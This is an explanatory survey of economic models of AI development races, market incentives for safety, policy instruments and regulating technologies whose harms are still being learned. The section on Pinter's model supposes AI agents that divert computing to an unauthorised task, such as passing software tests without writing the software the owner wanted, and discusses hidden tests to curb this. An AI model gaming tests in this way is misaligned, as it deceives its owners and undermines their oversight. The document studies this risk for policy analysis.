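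Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 that the firms can't change. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard that may grow with the distance, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β.

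Racing raises a firm's capability faster than keeping pace with the threshold ("pacing"), by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α. Comparing these two amounts with the hazard gives three cases. The hazard here is a constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

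| Hazard from racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two amounts | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing regardless of circumstances |

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. For two firms tied at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, and racing is worth 0.345. But a slight leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

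Safety work that lowers the hazard above the threshold can therefore make a disaster more likely. Suppose this hazard is a constant 0.9 and the firms are pacing. If safety work cuts it to 0.4, racing becomes more profitable than pacing, and the firms race until a disaster happens. Work that raises the threshold faster has the opposite effect. At g = 0.9 the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms pace at much lower hazards. In this model, safety research therefore does more good by catching up with capability than by reducing the harm when capability runs ahead. Even so, when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

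If the leader is already far above the threshold, it prefers to keep racing, because a pause would mean losing years of growth while the state risk remained. Firms can therefore sustain an understanding to slow down more easily if they reach it before capability is far above the threshold.

Firms also need to see each other's progress. They often have internal models more capable than the ones they have released, which Fudenberg and Koh represent with a fixed lag before a new model becomes visible and starts to earn money. During the lag, a firm can break an understanding and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Information about rivals makes the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues more dangerous, but it supports restraint when firms can respond to it. The second case is closer to current AI development,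 where companies release models repeatedly and watch each other closely.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a harsher version in which a firm that stops cannot restart. The hazard comes from developing the technology and ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of capability. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first may lose ground for a long time before its rival follows.

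Trust matters separately from monitoring. Each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but if it is weak, two firms that are both willing to stop almost certainly will. At intermediate levels of suspicion, faster detection does not always help, because it also means that a firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops first.

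### Splitting the pressure to race into its parts

None of these models has realistic units of time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race in months and probabilities by adding rivals to his model of a single developer. Three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

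Each laboratory gives a constant share of its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety. A laboratory that delays reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. The question is how large this benefit must be for the laboratory to accept another month of delay.

Delay costs a laboratory two things. Its payoff arrives later, which costs 0.25 percent a month in discounting. It also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, which costs another 2.5 percent. A delay by one laboratory removes only a third as much hazard as the same delay by all three, and that laboratory ignores the benefit to the other two. So it slows down only if a month's delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. In symbols, the hurdle is

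Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain.

If the industry set one research share for all laboratories to maximise joint profit, no laboratory could gain on another by hurrying. They would then accept a month's delay for a hazard cut of only 0.25 percent. Gan divides the racing hurdle into 0.25 points for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality (the harm to rivals that each laboratory ignores) and 7.5 for the contest. The next table shows the results without the externality, the contest or both.

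| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even the smallest shares are not a complete halt, because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. After 69 months they have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, so 0.06 percent of it is more than all the compute they began with. Investors might not pay for that growth if capability barely improved for years. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the lowest chance of catastrophe it can achieve is 47 percent.

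The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it after the externality closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Of the 7.5 points attributed to the contest, 5 arise only because each laboratory ignores the harm to the other two. If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the average falls to 44 percent.

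The contest's large role also follows partly from the calibration. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and chooses κ to match. The calibration therefore attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the externality do not explain. The resulting κ is not extreme, since a laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time. But the outcome is very sensitive to κ. With half that value, laboratories put only 8 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If full speed carried less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, no κ would lead laboratories to put in the assumed half.

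More competitors also make the race faster in this model, but the reason differs from the fixed-pool model because each new laboratory brings its own compute. Two laboratories put 11 percent into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With four or five laboratories, the research share rises to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. These figures assume that an extra laboratory adds no danger of its own at a given pace. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall as the number of laboratories grows, but total risk still rises as that number goes from one to five.

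The maximum of 95 percent reflects a weakness in the model. A laboratory's payoff excludes revenue from customers during takeoff, so the laboratory loses nothing by taking every chip away from them. The same assumption affects the finding that laboratories partly offset required safety spending by speeding up research. If a rule raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the laboratories raise research from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe then falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed. A company that needs income to pay for its chips could not speed up so freely, so the real offset is probably smaller.

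One laboratory slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a rule for all three. If one cuts its research to the 0.06 percent set under the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. Gan applies this to the White House accord, which audits safety controls but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. In his model, the accord can lower risk through better safety work, but each company gains as much as before from going faster. An agreement that did limit speed would raise questions of competition law, because rivals would be deciding together how fast to improve their products.

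If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance the whole industry's frontier. In this extreme case, the laboratories would choose the coordinated pace without an agreement. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out people who would misuse the published work, because the catastrophe it covers is a loss of control over misaligned AI.

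### How people behave in a small race

All these results assume that developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play. They paired participants, who each chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

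*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players each chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 each that round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, which was split equally if they tied. The winner, but not the loser, could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

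Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The payoffs may explain the first failure. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe end up with 59 each. If one of them switches to Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, that player has a 10 percent chance of losing everything but still expects about 99. When it is 60 percent, the player expects about 103. Because these expected payoffs are so close, similar behaviour in the two groups is weak evidence that people ignore risk.

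The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe rose by a factor of about 1.8 if the other player had just chosen it. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. These results fit models in which firms match each other's restraint, and they suggest that the first moves in a race matter.

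The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates imply that a lead slightly raised the odds of choosing it again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns would need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

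The experiment also leaves out the shared risk that is central to the race models. A careless winner loses its own earnings, while the other player keeps theirs. The experiment therefore shows something about how people react to a rival, but not whether they would hold back to prevent a disaster that ruins both.

The experiment with human players had only two players per race, so it cannot show the effect of adding competitors. Pham and colleagues ran races of two to five players with language models in place of people and found no consistent effect of group size. Some models could recite the rules but not keep track of the state of the race, which makes them poor substitutes for companies.

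### When safety does not slow a developer down

The claim that competition reduces safety depends on safety putting a developer at a disadvantage in the race. In the 2013 report, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. In the fixed-pool model, a resource can serve speed or safety but not both. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* needs a weaker assumption. In its model, safety improves by itself without the firms spending anything on it, and the only conflict is over whether to wait for it.

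The equations of Jensen and colleagues allow for the opposite case, where θ is negative and better performance makes a system safer. At θ = −0.5, doubling performance raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by 41 percent with no further spending on safety. Their example is a self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it were both capable and safe. Competition then pushes companies toward the level of safety customers will pay for.

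Usefulness and safety can also conflict in the same car. Letting it drive on city streets as well as highways makes it more useful, but makes an equivalent level of safety more expensive. Research that improves the car may therefore reduce accidents while the decision to use it more widely increases them. Something similar is likely true of AI agents. Training an agent to follow instructions more reliably improves the product and prevents some harm, but giving the agent access to a company's payments and servers creates new ways for it to fail.

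A laboratory can also take compute for safety work from serving customers rather than from capability research. Its research then continues at the same speed, but it loses revenue, and whether that weakens it in the race depends on how soon it needs the money.

Competition is most likely to make developers cut safety work that delays a release or guards against failures that customers have not yet seen. Dean and Larsen count work that serves both safety and capability as capability research, which leaves roughly this kind of work in their safety category. Dual-purpose work needs less protection from competitive pressure, but it does not necessarily make the race safer. If it brings more capable systems sooner, developers have less time to learn how to control them.

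## What profit-seeking firms spend on safety

Companies invest in safety when someone pays them for it. If a chatbot's mistakes cost a business money, the business will pay more for one that makes fewer mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates how much safety these payments produce. Its economic model covers everyday failures such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

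### How access fees reward safety

One provider sells access to a language model to m competing clients. A travel agency, for example, might use the model in a chatbot and lose customers after the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first chooses an amount of safety training data, n, and then bargains with each client over the access fee. Each client can add safety data of its own, k, before the clients compete for customers. A client's cost per unit sold is

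c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b/N^β is the cost of failures that more training would prevent. N measures the safety of the finished product, and β sets how quickly failures become rarer as N grows. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data suit a client's task less well than the client's own data do.

Let A be the profit a client loses when its unit cost rises by one, and λ the price of its safety data. The client adds data until the next unit saves only what it costs, so

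N = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Clients want safer products when failures are expensive or sales are large. They will pay a higher fee for a safer model, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety even though it pays nothing when a client's chatbot fails. Through bargaining, the provider receives a share φ of what each client gains.

That share is also why the provider does too little. As long as clients do some safety work themselves, extra work by the provider only replaces data that they would otherwise have collected. It saves each client λρn^(ρ−1) per unit. Under a flat subscription fee, the provider stops when its share of these savings equals its own data price, λₚ:

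n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)).

The level that maximizes the industry's total profit has the same formula without φ. This level also maximizes market welfare, which Tsoy defines as all profits plus what consumers gain from the products.

Suppose there are ten clients, both data prices are 1, ρ is 0.5 and the provider captures half of the gains. The provider then chooses 6.25 units of data, although 25 would be best. Going from 6.25 to 25 would cost it 18.75 and save the clients 25, but its fees would rise by only 12.5. The clients would benefit if they paid for the extra data together, but each negotiates alone. The finished products are no less safe, because the clients make up the shortfall with their own data at greater total cost.

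The shortfall does reduce safety when clients add no data of their own, which happens if the provider serves many clients. With ten clients whose products are moderately close substitutes and β = 1, the finished products are about 19 percent less safe, as measured by N, than would be best for market welfare.

### Why rivalry among clients raises safety

A client with fewer failures has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the client but not for the industry as a whole, because rivals lose them. Competing clients therefore buy more safety than they would if they set the level together to maximise joint profit.

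With ten clients and the same moderately close products, a fall in one client's costs is worth four times as much to that client as to the industry. At β = 1, clients who do their own safety work choose twice the level that would maximise industry profit and about 3 percent more than the level that would maximise market welfare. With two clients, they choose 15 percent more than the level that would maximise industry profit but 13 percent less than the level that would maximise market welfare.

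Competing clients make their products safer than a cartel of the same firms would, but adding more clients can make each product less safe. When ten clients share the market instead of two, each sells less and so has less to gain from preventing failures. In the example, each product is about a third less safe with ten clients than with two.

In Tsoy's extension of the model, clients can threaten to switch to a competing provider. This threat forces the provider to lower its fees, but its best level of safety stays the same as long as it remains in business. The extension leaves out any race to be first, which causes most of the harm from competition between developers in other models.

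### Audits, fines and subsidies

The next table shows what each policy does in the model.

| Policy | Safety of finished products | Profit | Adoption of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of clients' products | Rises if the required level is above what clients already choose | Often falls | Clients may give up AI if the rule is too strict |
| Audits of the provider's model | Rises only if the rule demands more than clients would reach themselves | A moderate rule raises the industry's total but costs the provider | The provider may leave the market if the rule is too strict |
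| Fines for failures | Rises | Falls | May slow |
| Subsidy to clients | Rises if clients do their own safety work | Rises | Becomes more attractive |
| Subsidy to the provider | Rises if clients do none | Rises | Becomes more attractive |

Fines raise b, the cost of preventable failures. When clients do their own safety work and β = 1, doubling b makes products 41 percent safer. A subsidy that halves the price of clients' data has the same effect, but taxpayers fund it, whereas companies pay the fines. Moving existing liability from clients to the provider changes nothing, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees.

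A safety subsidy can be wasted if it goes to the wrong party. If clients still do some safety work, subsidizing the provider leads it to do more, but the clients cut back and the finished products stay as safe as before. A regulator therefore needs to know who is doing the safety work before choosing whom to subsidize.

The results also assume perfect enforcement. Even under that assumption, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety rule can make products less safe if it applies only to the companies that adapt a general model for particular uses. Rules for both those companies and the general model's developer avoid the problem. Tsoy attributes the less favourable result to the paper's simpler cost formula and to its leaving out competition between clients and bargaining over fees. Nobody has tested which model fits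 the industry better, so a rule that covers both kinds of company seems the safer choice.

### A harm that no customer will pay to avoid

Access fees can pay for safety only if the harm falls on the people who pay the fees. Suppose a provider could spend $4 million to fix a fault that costs each of ten clients $1 million in refunds. The fix would save the clients $10 million, and if the provider could raise its fees by half that amount, it would earn $5 million and come out $1 million ahead. Now suppose the same $10 million of damage is spread evenly over the whole economy, and the ten clients make up 1 percent of it. The fix would save them only $100,000, so fees would rise by $50,000. The provider would leave the fault alone, even though fixing it would still save society $10 million.

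Extinction risk is the extreme case. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh describes human survival as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they pay for it. Governments, like companies, receive only part of the benefit of their safety spending. Australia has about a third of 1 percent of the world's population. If a safety programme prevented 1,000 expected deaths worldwide, it would be worth $10 billion at the usual $10 million a life, but only about $35 million of that benefit would go to Australians. A government that counted only its own citizens would refuse to spend $50 million on the programme and would hope that another country paid for it.

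Leigh adds that the people with the most to lose have not been born yet. They cannot vote, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay anyone to protect them. Politicians also get little credit for averting a disaster, so they tend to favour responding to crises over preventing them.

A fine could make a company take account of harm to everyone if a court can trace the damage and the company can afford to pay. After an extinction there would be no court and no company, so only measures that take effect beforehand, such as audits and subsidies, can help. But somebody has to decide how much safety these measures should aim for, because nobody can work out the right amount from customers' losses.

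### How wages restrain misdirected AI

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, includes both private and shared losses in one model. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, supposes that firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which divide it between useful work, a, and an unauthorised task, b. An agent might, for example, find ways to pass a software test without writing the software that the owner wanted. Each agent maximises

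M × profit + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀),

where the second term is its score on the unauthorised task, ψ is the weight on that score and b₀ sets how quickly extra diversion stops adding to it. M is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep, given that a disaster may strike every firm at once. The owner loses useful output when an agent diverts capacity, so part of the harm is private. The rest is shared, because total diversion raises the chance of the disaster, or "common loss", which destroys part of the economy's output.

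Diversion lowers wages, which partly limits further diversion. In Pinter's main examples, if every agent halves its useful work, output falls by 13 percent. Firms then want fewer workers, so wages also fall by 13 percent. Because useful computing is scarcer and labour is cheaper, the profit from one more unit of useful computing rises by 74 percent, compared with 59 percent if wages had not changed. The agent therefore has more reason to return to useful work. This restraint works only if profit is part of the agent's objective. An agent trained only to pass tests would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

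The risk of a disaster that hits all firms weakens the restraint on agents. If there is a 20 percent chance of losing half of all output, a firm expects to keep 90 percent of its profit, and useful work becomes 10 percent less valuable to the agent. The score on the unauthorised task keeps its full value, because a passed test still counts after the disaster. Agents then divert more to that task, which makes the disaster more likely. No single firm can stop this, because its own agents have almost no effect on the total amount diverted.

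The same economy can settle into very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, where the disaster destroys 99 percent of output, agents might divert 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity. The chance of disaster is about 14 percent in the first state and almost 99 percent in the last. Which state occurs depends on what the agents expect, because agents that expect a disaster have little reason to do useful work.

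These inputs are only illustrative. To get more plausible ones, Pinter asked four language models for values and collected twelve sets of answers. The central answers imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent a year, and that only one state is possible. In two of the more pessimistic scenarios, the chance is 68 and 83 percent. The answers are language models' guesses about AI systems, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

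### Why firms may install too much capacity

Firms decide how much AI capacity to install before production starts. Each owner allows for its agents diverting some of that capacity, but treats wages and the chance of disaster as fixed, although both rise when all firms expand together.

In Pinter's worked example, firms install 1 unit of capacity and agents divert 34 percent of it. The chance of a disaster that destroys half of output is 6.6 percent. In welfare terms, capacity at the margin costs 0.200 per unit and is worth the same to its owner, but only 0.141 to society. Three quarters of this gap comes from the direct effect of extra capacity on the chance of disaster. Another fifth arises because expansion raises wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The rest comes from the extra diversion that the higher risk itself encourages.

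A social planner would install 0.86 units. The chance of disaster would fall to 5.7 percent, and later output would be about 3 percent lower. Welfare would rise by the equivalent of only about 0.2 percent more consumption, because the lost output would offset most of the benefit from lower risk and cheaper installation.

People in this model always keep some of their income in a disaster, so the disaster is not extinction. Pinter measures welfare with the logarithm of consumption, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Any chance of losing everything would outweigh every possible benefit, so the model could not produce a useful result.

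### A charge on capacity

Pinter proposes charging firms for each unit of capacity they install and returning the revenue to households as a lump sum. In the one-sector example, a charge of about 37 percent of the cost of installing the last unit would lead owners to choose the planner's 0.86 units, though the gain would be small. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes catastrophic risk from frontier development among the harms an AI tax might target, and notes that the risk imposes precautionary costs even if no catastrophe follows.

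Charging for capacity has the advantage that a government can count chips more easily than it can observe what agents do with them. The charge lowers risk by reducing the amount of AI in use, but it does not reward safety work, because a careful firm pays the same as a careless one.

A charge on installing capacity can also do harm if it falls on the wrong industry. Pinter's second example has two industries, which can be thought of as software and consumer devices. Software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity from useful work, and device agents divert only 0.25 percent. When device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws software agents back to useful work. The market therefore installs too little capacity in devices. A charge of 10 percent of the average marginal installation cost raises welfare by the equivalent of 0.08 percent of consumption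 if only software firms pay it, and lowers welfare by 0.03 percent if only device makers do. If both pay, welfare rises by 0.05 percent.

A small charge on both industries raised welfare in all 27 variations that Pinter tried, so a uniform charge looks less risky than one aimed at a single industry. The argument for more capacity in devices also no longer holds when buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

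### Moving money from capacity to verification

In Pinter's model, owners can also spend money on verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to score well without doing the work. This spending lowers ψ, the weight on the unauthorised task, and is the closest thing in the model to a safety budget.

When every firm verifies more, useful production grows and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. Firms would spend slightly too much on verification if there were no common risk. When there is common risk, extra verification also makes a disaster less likely, and the total effect can be good or bad.

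If all firms together move a little money from capacity to verification, starting from the amounts they would choose for themselves, welfare rises as long as risk is not too strongly self-reinforcing. Total spending stays the same, and agents divert less. The better control makes up for the smaller stock of computing, so useful output does not fall, and disaster becomes less likely.

In Pinter's numerical example, firms already spend about 27 percent of their combined capacity and verification budget on verification, and shifting slightly more of the budget to verification would still help. The percentage depends on assumed costs, so it doesn't show what a real company should spend. The benefit of shifting toward verification is better supported, because it holds in both the one-industry and two-industry versions of the model.

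## Regulating a technology while its harms are still being learned

A regulator can set a charge or subsidy more accurately if it knows how dangerous a technology is. Regulators are still learning how dangerous AI is, and they may know more in a few years. Waiting to adopt a technology delays its benefits, but it also keeps open the choice not to adopt it. That choice has value, which economists call option value, if people could not easily give up the technology after it turned out to be harmful.

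### Why waiting can pay

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, and society learns over time whether it will. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots after finding that they harm learning. The model measures damage in lost output, so it does not cover extinction.

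Suppose, for example, that a technology brings $100 billion of benefits in each of two periods if everyone uses it. There is a 10 percent chance that it also does $500 billion of damage in each period. After the first period, everyone learns whether it does this damage, but people who have started using it cannot stop.

Using the technology in the first period brings an expected net gain of $50 billion. If society waits, it gives up that gain but avoids a 10 percent chance of being stuck with a net loss of $400 billion in the second period. Avoiding that chance is worth $40 billion, less than the expected gain, so society should adopt the technology immediately.

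Now suppose the technology becomes twice as powerful by the second period, doubling both its benefits and its damage. Waiting still costs $50 billion, but it now avoids an expected loss of $80 billion, so society should wait. Faster growth favours delay here because early adoption may leave society stuck with a more harmful technology, while a society that waits can still get the improved technology later if it proves safe.

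Some uses should still begin immediately. If a use has the same benefits but would do only $300 billion of damage, waiting costs $70 billion and avoids an expected loss of only $40 billion, even with the doubling. Adoption is therefore gradual, starting with the least dangerous uses.

### How long to wait

In the full model, when the two technologies suit a sector equally well, the sector should switch once

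Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where Q_N and Q_O are output with the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which is the old technology's forgone output plus the new technology's damage in excess of its output, where d is damage per unit of output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g gives the present value of a loss that grows forever.

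Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that the new technology will cause one, so more sectors switch to it. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent, twice a median survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to count lesser harms too. A disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. With 4 percent discounting and 2 percent growth in the old technology, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

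Faster growth leads the first sectors to adopt sooner and later sectors to wait longer. Solving the rule with these inputs shows that the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18. The faster-growing technology is more widely used until about year 22, when less than a tenth of the economy uses either, and less widely used after that.

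The delay also depends on the damage being permanent. At 3.8 percent growth and 4 percent discounting, permanent damage has a present value of 500 times its initial yearly amount, compared with about 71 times at 2.6 percent growth. If sectors could escape the damage after 20 years, the multiples would be about 20 and 17. Full adoption would then take about 15 years for the faster-growing technology and 25 for the slower one, reversing the order. So the result applies to harms that cannot be undone within a few decades. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where damage is smaller than the technology's output.

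The model may also be too optimistic because it assumes that a disaster is equally likely in any year, however powerful the technology has become. Under that assumption, a decade without a disaster is reassuring about more advanced versions too. If the danger instead rises with capability, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of growth and risk, years of safe experience with weak AI systems provide much less evidence about strong ones.

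### Why firms switch too early

Firms follow the same rule but count only the damage they bear. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, the damage to society in the worst sector is five times output, while the firm bears about 2.2 times output. Solving the firms' rule gives full adoption after about 31 years at the lower growth rate and 40 at the higher one, compared with 43 and 59 when all the damage to society is counted.

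Firms may also adopt the technology first in sectors where it does the most harm. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company. A tax at the same rate in every sector delays adoption but cannot change the order, which depends on the losses firms themselves would bear. A separate tax for each sector would correct the order if the regulator knew the damage in each. A simpler policy is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough and let firms in other sectors decide when to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this to the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for high-risk uses.

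### When people learn by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. In Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the chance of discovering a harm instead equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, so society learns nothing from a delay during which nobody uses it.

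The next table applies different ways of learning to the two-period example, with a 10 percent chance of harm, a technology that doubles in power and users who cannot stop.

| How society learns about harm | Best share of use in the first period | Expected net benefit over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | 100% | $150 billion |
| Time alone reveals the truth | 0% | $180 billion |
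| The chance of discovery equals the share of use | 81% | $153 billion |
| A trial with 5% of users reveals the truth | 5% | $178.5 billion |

The second and third rows differ only in the source of information, but the best policy changes from waiting to using the technology widely. Society still holds back 19 percent of use, because discovering a harm helps little if it is too late for anyone to avoid it.

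Learning by using can justify adopting a technology even when it looks harmful on average. If the chance of harm is 22 percent, full use in the first period has an expected net loss of $10 billion. A society that could learn nothing should never adopt the technology, and one that learned from time alone should wait. But if use reveals harm, the best initial adoption share is 47 percent. If people could also stop using the technology later, the best initial share would be 100 percent, because full use would reveal any harm in time to withdraw it.

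Gans concludes that learning by using generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. Laboratory tests can miss harms that arise as people change their behaviour. For example, a test can show whether a chatbot answers an exam question, but not whether students stop studying once they all have chatbots.

The last row of the table weakens the case for rapid adoption. Learning may require some use of the technology, but not wide use, and a small trial is nearly as good as learning from time alone. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) himself recommends more small experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms while people can still limit the damage. It is therefore more useful to ask how much each additional user would reveal than whether to speed up or slow down. If the harm is extinction, learning from it is useless, so a trial would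 have to reveal warning signs first.

### Improving a harmful technology

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, argues that once use has shown a technology to be harmful, society may do better to "double down" and put most of its research into that technology than to focus on developing an alternative. Suppose each advance in the technology adds $10 billion of benefits, while the harm stays at $15 billion. The technology is not worth using after one advance, but it brings a net gain of $5 billion after two. With these numbers, and an alternative that nobody has yet developed or used, doubling down is the best policy if the alternative has more than a one-in-three chance of being equally harmful.

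This conclusion requires harm to stay the same as benefits grow. If harm grew in proportion, as it does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the second advance would bring $20 billion of benefits and $30 billion of harm. The argument for doubling down applies to a chatbot whose mistakes do about the same harm however useful it becomes, but it applies poorly to AI that might escape human control, because a more capable system could probably do more damage.

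Gans also compares ways to regulate the two technologies. A ban on research does worst, because people can keep using the harmful version that already exists. A ban on use prevents that, but a tax equal to the harm does at least as well, since it allows use if the technology becomes good enough to justify the harm. Making companies liable for damage can do better still. A tax on known harm leaves an unproven alternative untaxed, whereas liability gives its users a reason to consider harm that nobody has found yet. For liability to work this way, users have to judge the risk correctly and be able to pay for the damage.

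### Why liability fails when beliefs differ

Developers may honestly consider their products safer than regulators do. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show why this undermines a tax on harm. Suppose a product would earn its developer $100 million but might do $500 million of damage to other people. The developer puts the chance of damage at 10 percent and the regulator puts it at 30 percent. If the developer has to pay for any damage, it expects to pay $50 million, so it releases the product. The regulator expects $150 million of damage and would prefer to keep the product off the market.

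Tripling the penalty would stop this developer. But a developer who agreed with the regulator about the risk would then expect to pay three times the expected damage, and might abandon products worth releasing. A larger penalty is also more likely to exceed what a company can pay.

The regulator could instead charge a $150 million tax before release, based on its own estimate. That would stop the release, but it would not lead the developer to run a trial of the right size. An optimistic developer expects a trial to show that the product is safe, so it sees more value in running one and less danger to the people who take part. To correct for this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs, which it cannot observe. If it required developers to report their beliefs, they could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

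Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the size of the trial, then use the results to decide whether to approve the product or order its withdrawal. Suppose a trial with 1 million people would certainly reveal the risk, and one with 250,000 would reveal it half the time. That knowledge is worth $100 million, and the regulator expects each participant to add $100 of net harm. The best trial then has 250,000 people, with $50 million of expected benefit and $25 million of expected harm. A developer who expected only $50 of harm per participant would want all 1 million. The regulator can set the limit at 250,000 without knowing what the developer believes.

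This policy achieves the best possible outcome in the 2026 version of the model. In the abstract of the 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. Both versions favour testing, but the role of liability evidently depends on how the model represents approval.

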